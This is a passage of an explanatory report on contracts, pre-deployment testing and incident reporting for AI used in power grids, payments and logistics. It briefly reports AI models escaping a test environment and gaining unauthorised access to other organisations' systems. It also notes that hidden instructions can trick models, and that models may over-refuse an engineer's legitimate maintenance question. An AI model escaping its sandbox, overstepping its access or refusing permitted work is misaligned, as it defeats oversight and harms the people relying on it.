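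OMB is less firm about updates, which it covers only with optional terms. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. It also tells them to consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding AI features. These may be the most valuable terms in the memorandum for a control room.

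Common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, are also exempt. Specialised control-room software shouldn't qualify, because it isn't widely available to the public.

OMB does not appear to have replaced either memorandum as of early December 2026. It has also issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires terms on "unbiased AI" in federal contracts for large language models. That requirement could affect an assistant that summarises alarm logs, but it does not cover forecasting or switching tools.

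### State utility commissions

State commissions regulate private utilities in the United States and decide in rate cases which costs a utility can recover from customers. The usual test is prudence, meaning whether a reasonable manager who knew what the company knew at the time would have made the same decision. Consumer advocates and large customers can take part in these cases, request documents and question the company's witnesses. Rate cases are therefore among the few places where an outsider could ask how an AI tool performed in testing.

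Most of the questions, however, are about money. A $2 million AI tool may be one line in a $300 million grid modernisation plan and may draw no questions. Commissions do not seem to have decided any prominent case on whether an AI tool was accurate enough to buy.

A utility that fails the prudence test after an accident may have to bear the costs itself. In 2017, California's utilities commission refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge customers $379 million for costs from 2007 wildfires because the company had not shown that it managed its equipment prudently (application 15-09-010). A utility that installed an AI switching tool without testing it would be open to the same argument, though this case did not involve AI.

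Before an accident, pressure to keep bills down can work against safety. The company in the earlier example would have looked prudent in a rate case for retiring its independent backup, because that saved its customers money. Independent testing is also an easy expense to attack when nothing has gone wrong yet.

### A model contract, clause by clause

The fullest public template is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The Commission prepared the clauses for public bodies to attach to their main contracts, and calls the template a working document, not an official position. An infrastructure buyer will find some of the terms it needs covered much better than others.

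| Clause | What it secures | In the EU model clauses? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is present | The buyer knows what to test and which laws to check | Partly. The documents must describe the AI system and any pre-trained parts from other companies, but the supplier needn't declare AI elsewhere in its products |
| Test results | Evidence that the tool works before anyone relies on it | Yes. The supplier tests against thresholds set in advance, in the buyer's own environment on request |
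| Notice of model updates | Time to test a new version or refuse it | Partly. The supplier updates its documents after a substantial change, but needn't give advance notice |
| Logs | A record of what the AI did before a failure | Yes. The supplier hands over the logs it controls at the end of the contract. Real-time access is optional |
| Audit rights | A check on the supplier's claims | Yes. The buyer can audit once a calendar year or in relation to a substantial change |
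| Incident notice | Early warning of failures, including those at other customers | Mostly no. The supplier must have reporting procedures and tell the buyer about corrective action, but has no separate duty to report incidents to the buyer |
| Fallback operation | A way to keep working without the AI | No. The tool must be able to stop safely, but the supplier needn't provide a substitute |
| Liability | Compensation when the AI causes a loss | Partly. The supplier covers third parties' claims over intellectual property and data protection, but the clauses don't deal with blackouts or accidents |

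The audit clause lets the buyer bring in an independent auditor, interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions. If the supplier doesn't fix a defect by the deadline in the audit report, it is in default. The buyer pays for the auditor, and also pays the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit finds a breach.

The update clause is weaker than it looks because it covers only substantial changes, which the European Commission defines as changes that the supplier did not plan for in its original assessment and that affect compliance or alter the tool's purpose. A supplier that included monthly retraining in that assessment could retrain its model without triggering the clause. The general duty to keep risk documents up to date would still apply, but the buyer might learn about a new model only after it was already in use.

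The most important part for accuracy is an annex that the Commission left blank, where the buyer is supposed to fill in the required levels. A company that doesn't know what levels to require will probably copy them from the supplier's brochure. Another annex lets the buyer include an algorithm that isn't legally AI, which avoids arguments about whether an old statistical forecast counts as AI.

Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the 2025 revision of the clauses as minor and complains that the accompanying commentary doesn't properly explain how to fit them into a wider contract. This is a serious problem for infrastructure because the clauses lack terms on liability and fallback. Those terms have to come from the wider contract, and they will be left out if its drafters assume the AI clauses cover them.

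A lighter version of the EU model clauses covers AI that isn't high-risk, such as the load forecast. The Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement* describes this version as entirely voluntary and suited to tools that could still endanger health, safety or rights. Private companies can borrow from both versions. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance, treats them as a library of clauses for specific risks in its *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. A grid company could reasonably use the high-risk version's testing and audit terms even for a forecast that the law treats as low-risk.

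### Why buyers often don't get these terms

Getting suppliers to agree to terms is harder than knowing which terms to ask for. A small distribution company may have only two or three realistic suppliers of control-room software, all offering standard terms. The Bank of England's figures on concentration suggest that many financial firms are in a similar position with cloud services. Buyers can improve their chances by asking together. EU law allows joint tenders, and FERC saw potential value in a central place for utilities to share information about vendors. This would also save each vendor from answering hundreds of different questionnaires.

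Vendors also refuse in order to protect trade secrets, sometimes with good reason, since a competitor could learn a lot from a description of the training data. But a buyer can test a model without seeing its code or data. OMB tells agencies without this access to query the system and study its answers, or to give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results. It is probably worth giving up a demand for source code in return for a month of testing on the buyer's own storm data.

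Some vendors can't promise what the buyer wants. If a tool contains another company's general-purpose model, its vendor may not control when the developer changes or withdraws that model. The AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and most suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. This requirement doesn't apply to tools that aren't high-risk.

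Contract terms are hardest to get for AI that is added after the contract is signed. CIP-013 doesn't require utilities to renegotiate existing contracts, and OMB's purchasing memorandum applies to an agency's older contracts only when the agency extends them. An operator whose old control system gained AI through an update may therefore have a contract with no AI terms. Its best opportunity to add them is the next renewal of the maintenance agreement, when the vendor wants the operator to sign again.

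Even with a good liability clause, a buyer may recover very little. Suppose a vendor charges €300,000 a year and limits its liability to one year's fees, a common cap. If its tool causes a blackout that costs the grid company €20 million, the vendor would pay at most 1.5% of the loss. Households and shops that lost power have no contract with the vendor. For products sold after 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules will let people claim against software makers for injury and damage to private property, and a contract can't remove that right. The rules don't cover a company's own losses.

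### Where a contract can do better than the law

A contract has one great advantage over legislation, which is that the parties can write it for a single tool in a single control room. Legislators can't set a sensible accuracy threshold for every forecast in Europe, because a tolerable error depends on how much reserve power the operator has. The operator knows that figure. For the outage tool, it could require the vendor to:

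- deliver each new model, including one with only new parameters, to a test system 30 days before it goes live
- detect at least 90% of outages in a set of past storms that the vendor has never seen
- restore the previous version within an hour if the operator asks
- report any serious failure at another customer within 24 hours.

These numbers are examples, and an operator would have to choose its own. But each term covers something that the grid standards or the EU model clauses leave out, and the operator could check all but the last by itself.

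A contract with the vendor won't normally stop the operator from making its own mistakes, such as retiring the independent backup. The vendor has a reason to help prevent this, because it doesn't want the blame when its tool becomes the last safeguard. It could make the backup a condition of its accuracy guarantee, so the operator would have to tell the vendor before switching the backup off.

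## What must be tested before the AI goes live

A company with little bargaining power may get a contract without an accuracy test, and the law usually won't require one. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are the most complete legal requirements for testing AI before use. They don't start until December 2027, and most infrastructure AI will never have to meet them, but they are useful for judging the rules that do apply.

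Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the duties after July's changes. Nearly all fall on the provider. Suppose the provider is the vendor of the outage tool, which now switches load by itself, and that the tool is high-risk because it protects equipment at a critical entity.

### The duties in working terms

The vendor starts with risk management by listing the ways the tool could hurt someone, in normal use and in misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as staff leaving automatic switching on while a crew repairs a line. The vendor then removes the risks it can through design, adds safeguards against the rest, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has to keep reviewing the risks throughout the tool's life.

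As part of the same duty, the vendor must test the tool before selling it, using measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. This stops the vendor from choosing a flattering pass mark after seeing the results. But the Act doesn't specify how many cases the vendor needs, and a pass mark means little if the test is too small. If the tool detects 27 of 30 past outages, it has found 90% of them, but its true detection rate could plausibly be from 73% to 98% (the 95% confidence interval). If it detects 270 of 300, the range narrows to between 86% and 93%.

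The data duty covers the records used for training and testing. They must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. They must also reflect the setting where customers will use the tool, to the extent that its purpose requires. A vendor that trained its tool on data from power lines in the Netherlands would have to ask whether it works in the Alps, where ice brings lines down. The vendor must also identify important gaps in the data and how to address them. This is hardest for rare storms, even though they matter most.

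Before selling the tool, the vendor must write technical documentation showing how the tool meets each requirement, and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. Customers instead get instructions for use, which must state the accuracy they can expect, the conditions that could reduce it, and any changes to the tool that the vendor planned in its original assessment. A grid company may therefore know the declared accuracy without seeing the tests behind it, unless its contract gives it access to them.

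The tool must also log events automatically so that people can spot dangerous situations and monitor how it works. Vendors and customers must each keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so the vendor has some choice over what the outage tool records. If it logs switching commands but not the sensor readings behind them, an investigator could see what the tool did but not why.

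To allow human oversight, the vendor must design the tool so that staff can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. A safe stop is harder to define on a grid than in a factory, because halting a switching tool halfway through a sequence could leave a line overloaded, while halting a robot arm usually makes it safe. The operator should test the stop function before the tool goes live.

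Accuracy must be "appropriate" and stay consistent over the tool's life. The tool must also withstand faults, errors and attacks, including attempts to poison its training data. The Act mentions backup systems as one way to make a tool robust, but doesn't require them.

Quality management requires the vendor to have written procedures for design, testing, data and changes, and to set out who is responsible for what. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets all small and medium-sized vendors follow a simplified version, and these vendors probably include many specialist suppliers of grid software.

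Conformity assessment is the last step. The vendor checks its own work against the requirements, signs a declaration that the tool complies, and adds the CE marking. It must repeat the assessment if it later makes a substantial change.

### What these duties don't provide

The vendor of an infrastructure tool assesses it without any independent body. Article 43 requires this procedure for all of Annex III except biometrics, where the vendor must use an outside assessor if there are no official standards to follow. A CE marking on the outage tool would therefore be based on the vendor's own assessment.

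Self-assessment has some justification, because few outside assessors understand both machine learning and grid control. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to infrastructure later, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough assessors. Until then, a vendor that wanted an official outside assessment probably couldn't get one, because the European Union's new codes for approving assessors cover only biometrics among the Annex III uses.

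Under the Act's emergency procedure, a national authority can let a company use a high-risk system before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as protecting key infrastructure. But the authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements. An outage tool put into service during a crisis could therefore get an official check that it would not get in normal times.

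The more serious omission is that customers don't have to test the tool at their own sites. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and make sure any input data they control is suitable. But a tool could pass every test in the vendor's laboratory and then fail in a control room with older sensors and a slower network.

The Act requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess how most Annex III systems could affect people's fundamental rights, but Article 27 exempts critical-infrastructure systems. The exemption is reasonable for a tool that monitors transformers for overheating, but harder to justify for one that chooses which districts lose power in a shortage, since the same districts could lose it every time.

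Providers register most Annex III systems in an EU database, which is largely public. Under Article 49, they register infrastructure systems in national registers instead, which the Act doesn't require member states to publish because a public list could help an attacker. But a provider that uses the filter to exempt its infrastructure tool still has to register it in the EU database. The public may therefore be able to look up infrastructure tools that vendors consider low-risk, but not high-risk ones.

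### Only one technical standard is ready

Technical standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into criteria an engineer can check. Once the European Commission publishes a standard's reference in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a vendor who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

So far this has happened for one standard, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the European standards bodies, reported its publication in July. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The announcement's claim that the standard "changes everything" seems optimistic for a grid company, because EN 18286 covers how a vendor runs its business, and a well-run vendor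 can still sell a bad model.

The other standards for high-risk AI were still in development in October, according to European Parliament Research. A list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official website on standards, includes drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. It also includes a draft on evaluating computer vision, which could help buyers of warehouse robots or substation security cameras.

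Even a finished standard may not tell a company how much risk is acceptable. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from Germany's standards body DIN, is the German edition of the draft standard on risk management and was open for public comment until 11 November. The draft requires vendors to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level is acceptable, according to DIN's summary. This is understandable for a standard that covers both recruitment software and power lines, but it means the vendor will choose the level by default.

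The standards bodies have also shortened their process to make up for delays. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, with any comments left for the next version. Vendors get usable standards sooner, but the first editions may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

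### Three systems against the yardstick

The AI Act's main duties don't apply directly to any of the three systems below. The Commission's draft guidelines exclude load forecasts, Annex III doesn't cover ordinary fraud scoring, and the July amendment moved machinery to the list of products that other laws govern. The table therefore shows how much of each duty the sector rules already require. It assumes that all three operators are in the EU and that the robots went on sale after 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

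| AI Act duty | Grid load forecast | Payment fraud model | Warehouse robot fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Partial: cyber risk | Partial: technology risk, including major changes | Same, for physical dangers |
| Data quality | Partial: protection against tampering | Partial: a list of signals the checks must consider | Nothing specific until the added AI requirements, due by August 2028 |
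| Documentation | Nothing on how the vendor built or tested the model | Partial: an inventory and records of changes | Mostly the same |
| Logging | Partial: security events | Partial: payments must be traceable, but not the reasons for a score | Same for safety decisions, with data kept for a year |
| Human oversight | Partial: trained and certified control-room staff | Nothing specific to the model | Partial: remote stop and correction, but nothing on over-reliance |
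| Accuracy and robustness | Partial: cybersecurity and grid stability, but no accuracy test | Partial: resilience, plus a fraud limit for firms that skip extra identity checks | Partial: reliable safety controls, but no declared accuracy for the model |
| Quality management | Nothing for the forecast's vendor | Mostly the same if the bank builds the model | Partial: only if the manufacturer chooses that form of assessment |
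| Conformity assessment | Nothing | Partial: audits for firms that skip extra identity checks | Same or stricter for self-learning safety functions |

The robots come closest to meeting the standard because machinery law has long required manufacturers to consider how a machine could injure someone before they sell it. But that requirement covers the robots' safety functions, not the software that assigns their jobs.

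In the fraud column, the entry on quality management comes from the AI Act. The Act lets financial firms that provide high-risk AI meet most of its quality management duty by following financial governance rules. A company that sells a fraud model to banks may not be subject to those rules. Several of the payment rules also work only after launch. A bank measures its fraud rate on real payments, so its customers may discover a bad update before its auditors do. American supervisors still expect large banks to validate models, normally before use, which is closer to a test before launch.

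Data quality has the weakest row overall. None of its entries requires training data that represent current conditions.

The forecast also has the fewest requirements, although this may matter less than it appears from the table. Forecasts are unusually easy to test, because an operator can run the new one alongside the old one for a year and compare both with actual demand every day. An operator can't test a robot's ability to notice a person lying on the floor this way. The law doesn't require the forecast comparison, but a sensible operator will probably run it.

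### Voluntary guidance for control rooms

The most practical advice on testing is in the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partners. It has four principles: understand AI, consider whether and how to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The second principle includes asking whether an established technology would do the job, a question AI vendors have little reason to raise.

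The agencies recommend testing in stages. The operator starts with simple simulations on dedicated test equipment, where problems are quick to find and fix. It then moves to more realistic systems that are still separate from live operations, including real hardware connected to the simulation. It should try the AI in production only after enough testing on these systems, and should keep testing after that. For the outage tool, this could mean replaying old storms on a simulated grid, then connecting the tool to spare switchgear before connecting it to a live line.

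The agencies also tell operators to find out how often the AI raises false alarms compared with real ones. As in payment fraud detection, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, and staff would then learn to ignore it.

The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. The warning doesn't rule out using one to summarise maintenance reports. It is less clear whether the warning applies when an engineer relies on such a summary to decide if a line is safe to touch.

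The failsafe advice comes closest to solving the problem of the retired backup. CISA and its partners recommend that operators:

- set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control
- plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails
- add the AI's new ways of failing to existing safety and emergency procedures.

An operator that followed this advice would have to notice when its fallback was no longer available. It would also need staff who could still do the job by hand, so the agencies recommend training people to check the AI against other sensors or their own senses.

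The guidance gives few numbers. Its worked example, a maintenance system for a generator, names only one risk, that the company might replace equipment too early. The example calls for reliable detection of failures but sets no limit on how many the system can miss, although a missed failure could wreck the generator. The agencies also acknowledge that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment.

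NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure could be more specific. NIST had no draft when it published its concept note in April 2026, and was still inviting operators and suppliers to join a mailing list. The note lists rigorous testing, predictable behaviour and fail-safe operation among the needs the profile will address.

One of the note's most useful ideas is a "verified region of validity", the range of conditions in which someone has shown that the AI works. Suppose an operator has tested its load forecast on days between -5°C and 35°C. If the temperature falls to -12°C, the model will still produce a number that looks reliable. A system that followed NIST's approach would warn the control room that the forecast is outside its tested range, and the operator could then hold more power in reserve. No rule in the table requires such a warning for a load forecast.

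### Why a safe model can make an unsafe product

Vendors may build a control-room assistant on a general-purpose model whose developer has published long reports on its safety tests. These reports mostly cover other dangers.

The AI Act treats the two kinds of testing separately. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with making weapons. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it for its intended purpose, and nothing in the Act lets a vendor substitute the Article 55 evaluation for this test.

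Suppose the assistant summarises 400 alarms for the shift leader during a storm. It could leave out the one alarm that matters, confuse line 14 with line 41, or rely on an old network diagram that the vendor forgot to replace. The summary could arrive after the shift leader has had to act, or not at all if the storm cuts the internet connection. The model's developer can't test for most of these problems because it has never seen the control room, the diagram or the vendor's software.

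A good average score isn't enough either. If 99.5% of the summaries are correct and the assistant writes 200 a day, the control room will get about one wrong summary every day. That might be tolerable if staff also read the alarms themselves, but the assistant is meant to save them from doing so. Language models usually have some randomness built in, as CISA and its partners point out, so the assistant could pass a test one day and fail it the next. The operator should therefore run each test several times.

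Some safety features could even hinder legitimate work. If a model is trained to refuse help with attacking a power grid, an engineer who asks it how to disable a protective relay for maintenance could look like an attacker, and the model might refuse to answer when the engineer urgently needs help.

Evaluations of the model are still worth reading. If they show that instructions hidden in a document can easily trick the model, it would be a poor choice for an assistant that reads emails from outside the company. Article 53 generally requires developers to disclose their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them. But this information goes to the vendor, not necessarily to the grid company, and developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risks.

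The grid company would learn more by replaying a past storm through the finished product, with its own staff using it and the internet connection switched off halfway through. It could also insert a few wrong summaries to see whether the staff notice.

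## Which AI failures must be reported, and to whom

Even good tests miss some failures, so regulators also rely on companies to report what goes wrong in use. For infrastructure, the trigger is usually an outage, a cyberattack, an injury or a financial loss. A company rarely has to report an AI model's mistake unless it led to one of those.

These are the main EU and US duties, including some that don't apply yet.

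| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadlines | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" linked to high-risk AI | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where it happened |
| NIS2 | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report after a month | National cyber response team or NIS2 authority |
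| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | An incident that significantly disrupts an essential service, or could | 24 hours, then a detailed report within a month | National authority for critical entities |
| DORA | A "major" incident, judged by set thresholds | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and at most 24 hours after it notices | National financial supervisor |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited vulnerability or severe security incident in a digital product | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
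| CIP-008 | A malicious act or suspicious event that compromises a high- or medium-impact grid system, or an attempt | 1 hour; end of the next day for an attempt | CISA and the electricity industry's information-sharing centre |
| Form DOE-417 | Emergency cuts of 100 MW or more; uncontrolled loss of 300 MW for 15 minutes; 50,000 customers without power for an hour | 1 hour for the first two, 6 hours for the third | US Department of Energy |
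| CIRCIA | A qualifying cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA, once the final rule takes effect |
| NHTSA's crash order | A crash with automated driving in use shortly before | 5 days if serious, monthly if minor | NHTSA |

### What the AI Act counts as serious

*Article 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the provider responsible for reporting. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its AI probably contributed to the incident, and no later than the deadlines in the table, which run from when it learns of the incident. An operator that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authority.

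The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the AI in any way that might affect a later search for the causes. A provider that retrains its model every month would have to be careful, because the next update could replace the version that failed.

The definition in Article 3(49), quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague.

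"Irreversible" is the hardest word for a power company to apply. If an AI tool causes a six-hour blackout in a large city, the disruption is serious, but it ends when the power comes back. On a literal reading, it may not be the kind of infrastructure disruption that has a two-day reporting deadline. The blackout might still have to be reported if someone died or was badly hurt, or if it destroyed a transformer that takes a year to replace.

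The European Commission was supposed to publish guidance by August 2025. It issued a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) but does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. According to the law firm Hunton, malfunctions under the draft can include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime. That would cover a model that has drifted, but the provider has to report the drift only if it leads to one of the four harms.

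Article 73 also has an exception for providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. For most Annex III systems, including infrastructure AI, the AI Act only requires these providers to report breaches of fundamental rights. Digital Policy Alert says the draft guidance discusses how this exception works with NIS2, DORA and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. If authorities treat NIS2 as equivalent, a grid company that built its own switching tool could report a blackout under NIS2 alone, without having to mention AI. An outside vendor with no equivalent duties would have to file the full AI Act report for the same failure.

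Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably won't cover any infrastructure AI until 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the July amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The first of those sections contains the rules that make a system high-risk. The exemption for older designs appears to cover reporting too, so an operator could use a tool from 2026 for decades without its failures ever becoming reportable under the Act.

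Freshfields, another law firm, points out that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI told the AI Office about an incident in July 2026 in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. A grid company can't rely on this duty to learn about faults in a control-room assistant, because the developer reports to the AI Office and may never hear about the assistant's mistakes.

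### Which rules require an attacker

NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services that depend on computer systems. A faulty update can therefore count as an incident even if nobody attacked the system, although the company's first warning must state whether it suspects a malicious act. The EU has set numerical reporting thresholds for cloud providers and some other digital firms, but not for grid companies or couriers, which have to rely on national guidance or their own judgment.

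The Critical Entities Resilience Directive is broader still, because it covers anything that disrupts an essential service. Its duties generally start ten months after the government notifies an operator that it is a critical entity, so an operator notified in August 2026 would have to start reporting in June 2027. Banks don't have to report under this directive because DORA covers them.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in their digital products, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A vendor would have to report that an attacker had tampered with its forecasting model, but not that the model had made a wrong forecast because it was trained on mild winters.

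In the United States, the two main reports for the grid also differ in whether the cause matters. CIP-008 covers only malicious acts and suspicious events, so it excludes an ordinary model error, however much damage the error does. DOE-417 must be filed for some losses of power, whatever the cause. NERC requires a similar report within 24 hours for large losses of load, but accepts the DOE form instead.

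The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is not yet in operation. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finalise the rule, which was still under White House review on 10 November 2026. Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. When the rule does take effect, it won't help much with AI mistakes, because the Act covers events that jeopardise systems or data "without lawful authority", which doesn't describe a badly trained model that the company installed itself.

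NHTSA's order on automated vehicles, revised in June 2025, comes closest to requiring the information an AI failure report would need. Developers and operators must report crashes on public roads if the automated system was engaged in the 30 seconds beforehand. On the form, they state whether the system was engaged and which version it was running, so investigators can compare crashes before and after an update. But the order doesn't require them to report a driverless truck that misses a car by half a metre or stops in a live lane for an hour, if no crash results.

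### A forecast that reserves cover

Suppose a grid operator's AI predicts an evening peak of 18,500 MW, and actual demand is 20,000 MW. The forecast is 1,500 MW too low, a 7.5% error and a very bad day for a large grid. The operator has 1,800 MW in reserve, so nobody loses power. If the reserves cost €200 per MWh more than the planned supply and run for three hours, the mistake costs €900,000:

1,500 MW × 3 hours × €200 = €900,000

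The operator probably doesn't have to report this anywhere. In the US, it hasn't cut off any customers, and nothing malicious or suspicious happened. In the EU, the forecast is outside the AI Act's high-risk category under the Commission's draft. Financial loss counts under NIS2 only if it results from an incident, and a wrong prediction from intact data doesn't obviously compromise anything. An authority could argue that the event could have disrupted supply, since only 300 MW was left, but the operator could reply that reserves exist to cover bad forecasts.

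Now suppose the model made the same error but the operator had only 1,200 MW in reserve. It has to cut off 300 MW of demand, so in the US it must file form DOE-417 within an hour. In the EU, an operator already bound by the resilience directive would have to notify its national authority within 24 hours if the disruption was significant. DOE-417 lists causes such as weather, equipment failure and operator action, but has no entry for AI, so the operator might choose "other" or blame the weather.

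### A fraud model that refuses good payments

A bank has 2 million customers who make 3 million card payments a day, or 125,000 an hour if they are spread evenly. A vendor's update makes the fraud model refuse 10% of legitimate payments for six hours. The bank wrongly refuses about 75,000 of the 750,000 payments attempted in that time.

A bad model's failure may fall outside DORA's general definition of an incident, but banks and payment firms must also report major "operational or security payment-related" incidents, whether or not technology caused them. An incident is major if it affects an important service and meets at least two of the thresholds below. A separate threshold covers data losses, and certain break-ins count as major by themselves.

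| Threshold | The bank's figures | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of the service's customers, or more than 100,000; or more than 10% of a normal day's payments | At most 75,000 customers (3.75%) and 2.5% of payments | No |
| Press coverage, repeated complaints or similar damage to reputation | Thousands of people embarrassed at the till | Almost certainly |
| Lasts over 24 hours, or over 2 hours of downtime in systems behind important functions | Six hours, with most payments still working | Arguably |
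| Effects in two or more EU countries | Depends on where the customers are | Possibly |
| Costs and losses above €100,000 | About €6,000 in lost card fees | Not unless complaints are expensive to handle |

The fee estimate assumes an average payment of €40 and a fee of 0.2%, the EU cap for consumer debit cards. Shops may have lost most of the €3 million in sales, but only the bank's own costs and losses count toward the threshold.

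The answer therefore depends largely on whether the service was "down". DORA's detailed rules count partial unavailability as downtime, and a cautious bank would treat refusing one payment in ten as partial unavailability. It would then have to notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, send an update within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. If the model had refused half of all payments, the bank would also have passed the 10% threshold for payments, and the classification would have been much harder to dispute.

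The reporting form covers root causes such as malicious actions, process failures, system failures and human error. It has no field for AI, although the bank can mention the model in its written description.

A slower fault could do more harm yet go unreported. If the update instead raised the rate of wrong refusals from 0.1% to 0.5%, the bank would wrongly refuse about 12,000 more payments a day, or 360,000 in a month. The fault would last well beyond the 24-hour limit, but the bank would first have to recognise the refusals as a single incident.

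US banks must notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of deciding that a computer incident has materially disrupted service to a material portion of their customers. The rule covers incidents that no attacker caused, but a disruption affecting 3.75% of customers might be too small to count. The rule also prescribes no form for the notice, so banks don't have to state whether AI was involved.

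### A routing system that stops deliveries

A courier firm delivers 144,000 parcels a day in 1,200 vans. At 5 a.m. a new version of its routing model assigns parcels to the wrong vans. The firm stops work for eight hours to re-sort them, and 108,000 parcels arrive a day late.

In the EU, the firm probably has to report this under NIS2, because a computer failure severely disrupted its service. It would have to send a first warning within 24 hours of noticing the failure, but the directive doesn't require the warning to mention AI. A general haulier or warehouse operator with the same failure would usually have no duty to report it, since NIS2 doesn't cover such firms.

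Article 73 wouldn't apply to either company, because software that only routes parcels isn't high-risk. In the US, the company would probably have nobody to report to except its customers, unless the confusion in the warehouse seriously hurt a worker. OSHA requires work-related deaths to be reported within eight hours and hospital admissions within 24.

Different rules would apply if a warehouse robot injured a worker. Once the machinery rules include Article 73's reporting duties, the manufacturer should have to report serious incidents involving the robot's high-risk AI.

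### Wrong outputs and near misses

A model can give wrong answers for months while the service stays up. NIS2 is unclear on whether this must be reported, because it doesn't specify whether a bad prediction compromises the "integrity" of data. An attacker who changes a sensor reading does compromise it, but if the model makes a bad prediction from correct readings, a company can reasonably conclude that it has no incident to report.

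Reporting near misses is mostly voluntary. NIS2 defines them and lets companies report them, while Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies only after a harm has occurred. The American grid rules are stricter about near misses that involve attackers. Under CIP-008, a transmission operator has until the end of the next day to report a failed attempt to break into an important control system. But if its AI tool recommends opening the wrong breaker and an experienced employee notices in time, the company doesn't have to file a federal form.

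Suppose this happens 12 times in a year, twice at each of six companies that use the same tool. Each company might think it had two odd recommendations, which its staff handled well. Only the vendor could see the pattern, and only if its customers reported the incidents.

### Why nobody can count these failures

No official body appears to publish a reliable count of AI failures in power, payments or logistics. The US Department of Energy publishes summaries of DOE-417 reports, and DORA requires the European financial authorities to publish yearly figures on major incidents. Neither reporting form identifies AI, so researchers can't filter the data for AI failures. NHTSA's crash data identifies automated driving, but companies don't have to report miles driven, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate from that data alone.

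Public databases of AI incidents depend mainly on news coverage, so they are much more likely to include a security breach by a famous AI company than a bad forecast that costs a grid operator €900,000. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, for example, includes *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry about unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. AI generated the entry's summary, and a notice warns that the information does not represent the OECD's official views.

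Official investigations are far more detailed, but authorities usually conduct them only after large failures. European grid experts published a long technical reconstruction of the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which focused on rising voltage and equipment disconnecting and didn't identify AI as a cause. The reconstruction is useful evidence about that blackout, but it reveals little about smaller mistakes that people or reserve power corrected. Even for the PayPal outage, the public can't tell whether the failed filter used machine learning.

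A rough calculation shows how much could be missing. Suppose there are 1,000 AI failures in a year, companies notice 60% of them, and they trace half of those to the AI. If 5% of the traced failures pass a reporting threshold, regulators hear about 15:

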